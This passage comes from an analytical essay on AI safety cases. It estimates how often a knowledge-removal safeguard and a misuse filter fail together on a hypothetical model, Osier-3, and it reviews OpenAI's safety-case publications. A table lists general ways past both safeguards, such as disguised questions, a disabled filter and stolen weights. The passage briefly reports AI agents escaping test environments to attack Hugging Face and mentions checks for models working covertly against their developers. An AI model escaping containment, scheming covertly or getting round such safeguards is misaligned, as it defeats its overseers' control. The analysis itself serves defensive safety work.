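The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 10% and β = 20%, the result is 2% + 0.64%, or about 2.6%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.21% |
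| 50% | 5.3% | 0.50% |

If two safeguards fail independently, making each one ten times as reliable makes the pair 100 times as reliable. If 20% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the pair becomes only about 13 times as reliable. Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness would reduce the chance of all of them failing only from 2.6% to about 2.1%, so a safeguard with different weaknesses would be a better addition.

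The 10% has to cover everything an attacker might try, not just one question. If a misuse filter misses one dangerous question in ten, and its misses are independent, an attacker who asks 30 such questions has a 96% chance of getting at least one past it. The two safeguards together would then be little better than removal alone.

The next table shows which causes the two have in common.

| Cause | Removal | Misuse filter |
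|---|---|---|
| The experts' list leaves out a dangerous method | Fails | Fails |
| Pellworth uses the same classifier for both, and it misses some languages | Fails | Fails |
| The user asks only about harmless-looking pieces of ordinary biology | Fails | Probably fails |
| The user pastes in a hazardous paper | Fails | May work |
| The user disguises a dangerous question | Works, if the knowledge is gone | May fail |
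| An employee switches the misuse filter off | Works | Fails |
| Someone steals Osier-3's weights | Works until the thief retrains the model | Fails |
| Someone steals an unfiltered checkpoint | Fails | Fails |

Pellworth can reduce the shared causes by having different experts write the two lists and by using separate classifiers. The laboratory can estimate how often the safeguards fail together by trying every attack on each of them separately. If 40 of 400 attacks defeat the removal and 40 defeat the misuse filter, about four should defeat both when the failures are independent, and ten or eleven when β is 20%. This estimate leaves out attacks that neither Pellworth nor the laboratory has thought of, which may be the ones most likely to defeat both safeguards.

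Removal adds the most protection to a hosted model when its weights are stolen. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights during a year. The misuse filter would not stop the thief from misusing the model. If the thief fails to restore the virology knowledge half the time, removal cuts the yearly risk from theft to 1%. Filtering the training data has an advantage over unlearning, because it need not leave an older checkpoint that still has the knowledge and could be stolen.

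### Developers' current claims

OpenAI has recently started to use safety cases, but mainly for a different danger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

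The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that concentrate on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't cover a model's deployment. They recommend reviewing training datasets to stop models from earning rewards by cheating. This differs from filtering out hazardous knowledge, most of which a model would normally have learned before reinforcement learning began.

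The review procedure described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) could still suit a removal claim. After the safety case is written, a second person looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can then veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the case.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Knowledge removal isn't one of them. This makes sense for the main danger OpenAI discusses there, AI agents escaping their test environments, as some did in July when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can do that with general programming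 skills, which a developer could hardly remove from a model meant to write software.

That month OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations access to checkpoints, training data and source code as their assessments require. A removal auditor would need much of the same access, but the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

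OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is a closer example. OpenAI filtered some weapons-related material out of the model's training data. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, it also fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that the model stayed below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework. That test supports an inability argument, with filtering as an additional safeguard. Casper and colleagues mention a team that found the filtering ineffective.

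### Removal in the case for published weights

If Pellworth publishes Osier-3's weights, it loses its misuse filter and its control over users, and fine-tuning can undo the model's refusals. Removing knowledge by filtering the training data can withstand some further training, which is a good reason to make it central to the safety case for an open model. But the case must still show that the overall protection is sufficient, and having few other safeguards left does not make removal sufficient.

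Those who consider removal a minor layer of defense point out that dangerous biology overlaps with useful biology, and that users can give the model the missing papers. Clymer and colleagues add that removing the more general skills behind some dangerous plans might damage a model's reasoning. They still think removal can remain useful as models improve, because some plans need specific facts however capable the model is. Removing those facts helps only if they are hard to obtain, for example because they are scattered across thousands of documents.

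How much removal contributes to a safety case depends on what the model can do once it has the missing text. A weak model may be unable to help an attacker even when given every relevant paper, so removal adds little. Removal also adds little if the model is very capable, because an attacker may need to supply only a few papers and would lose little time. Removal matters most between these extremes, when the model could help an attacker if it had the knowledge, but restoring that knowledge would take a large, well-chosen collection of text.

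Pellworth could find out where Osier-3 falls by repeating the student experiment with a version that the laboratory has fine-tuned on the missing subject. The students would also get the relevant papers. The laboratory would need many more than 60 students for a convincing negative result. If the students still did no better with the model than with the papers alone, Pellworth would have an inability argument that didn't depend on the filter. If they did much better, the case for publishing would depend on the recovery cost.
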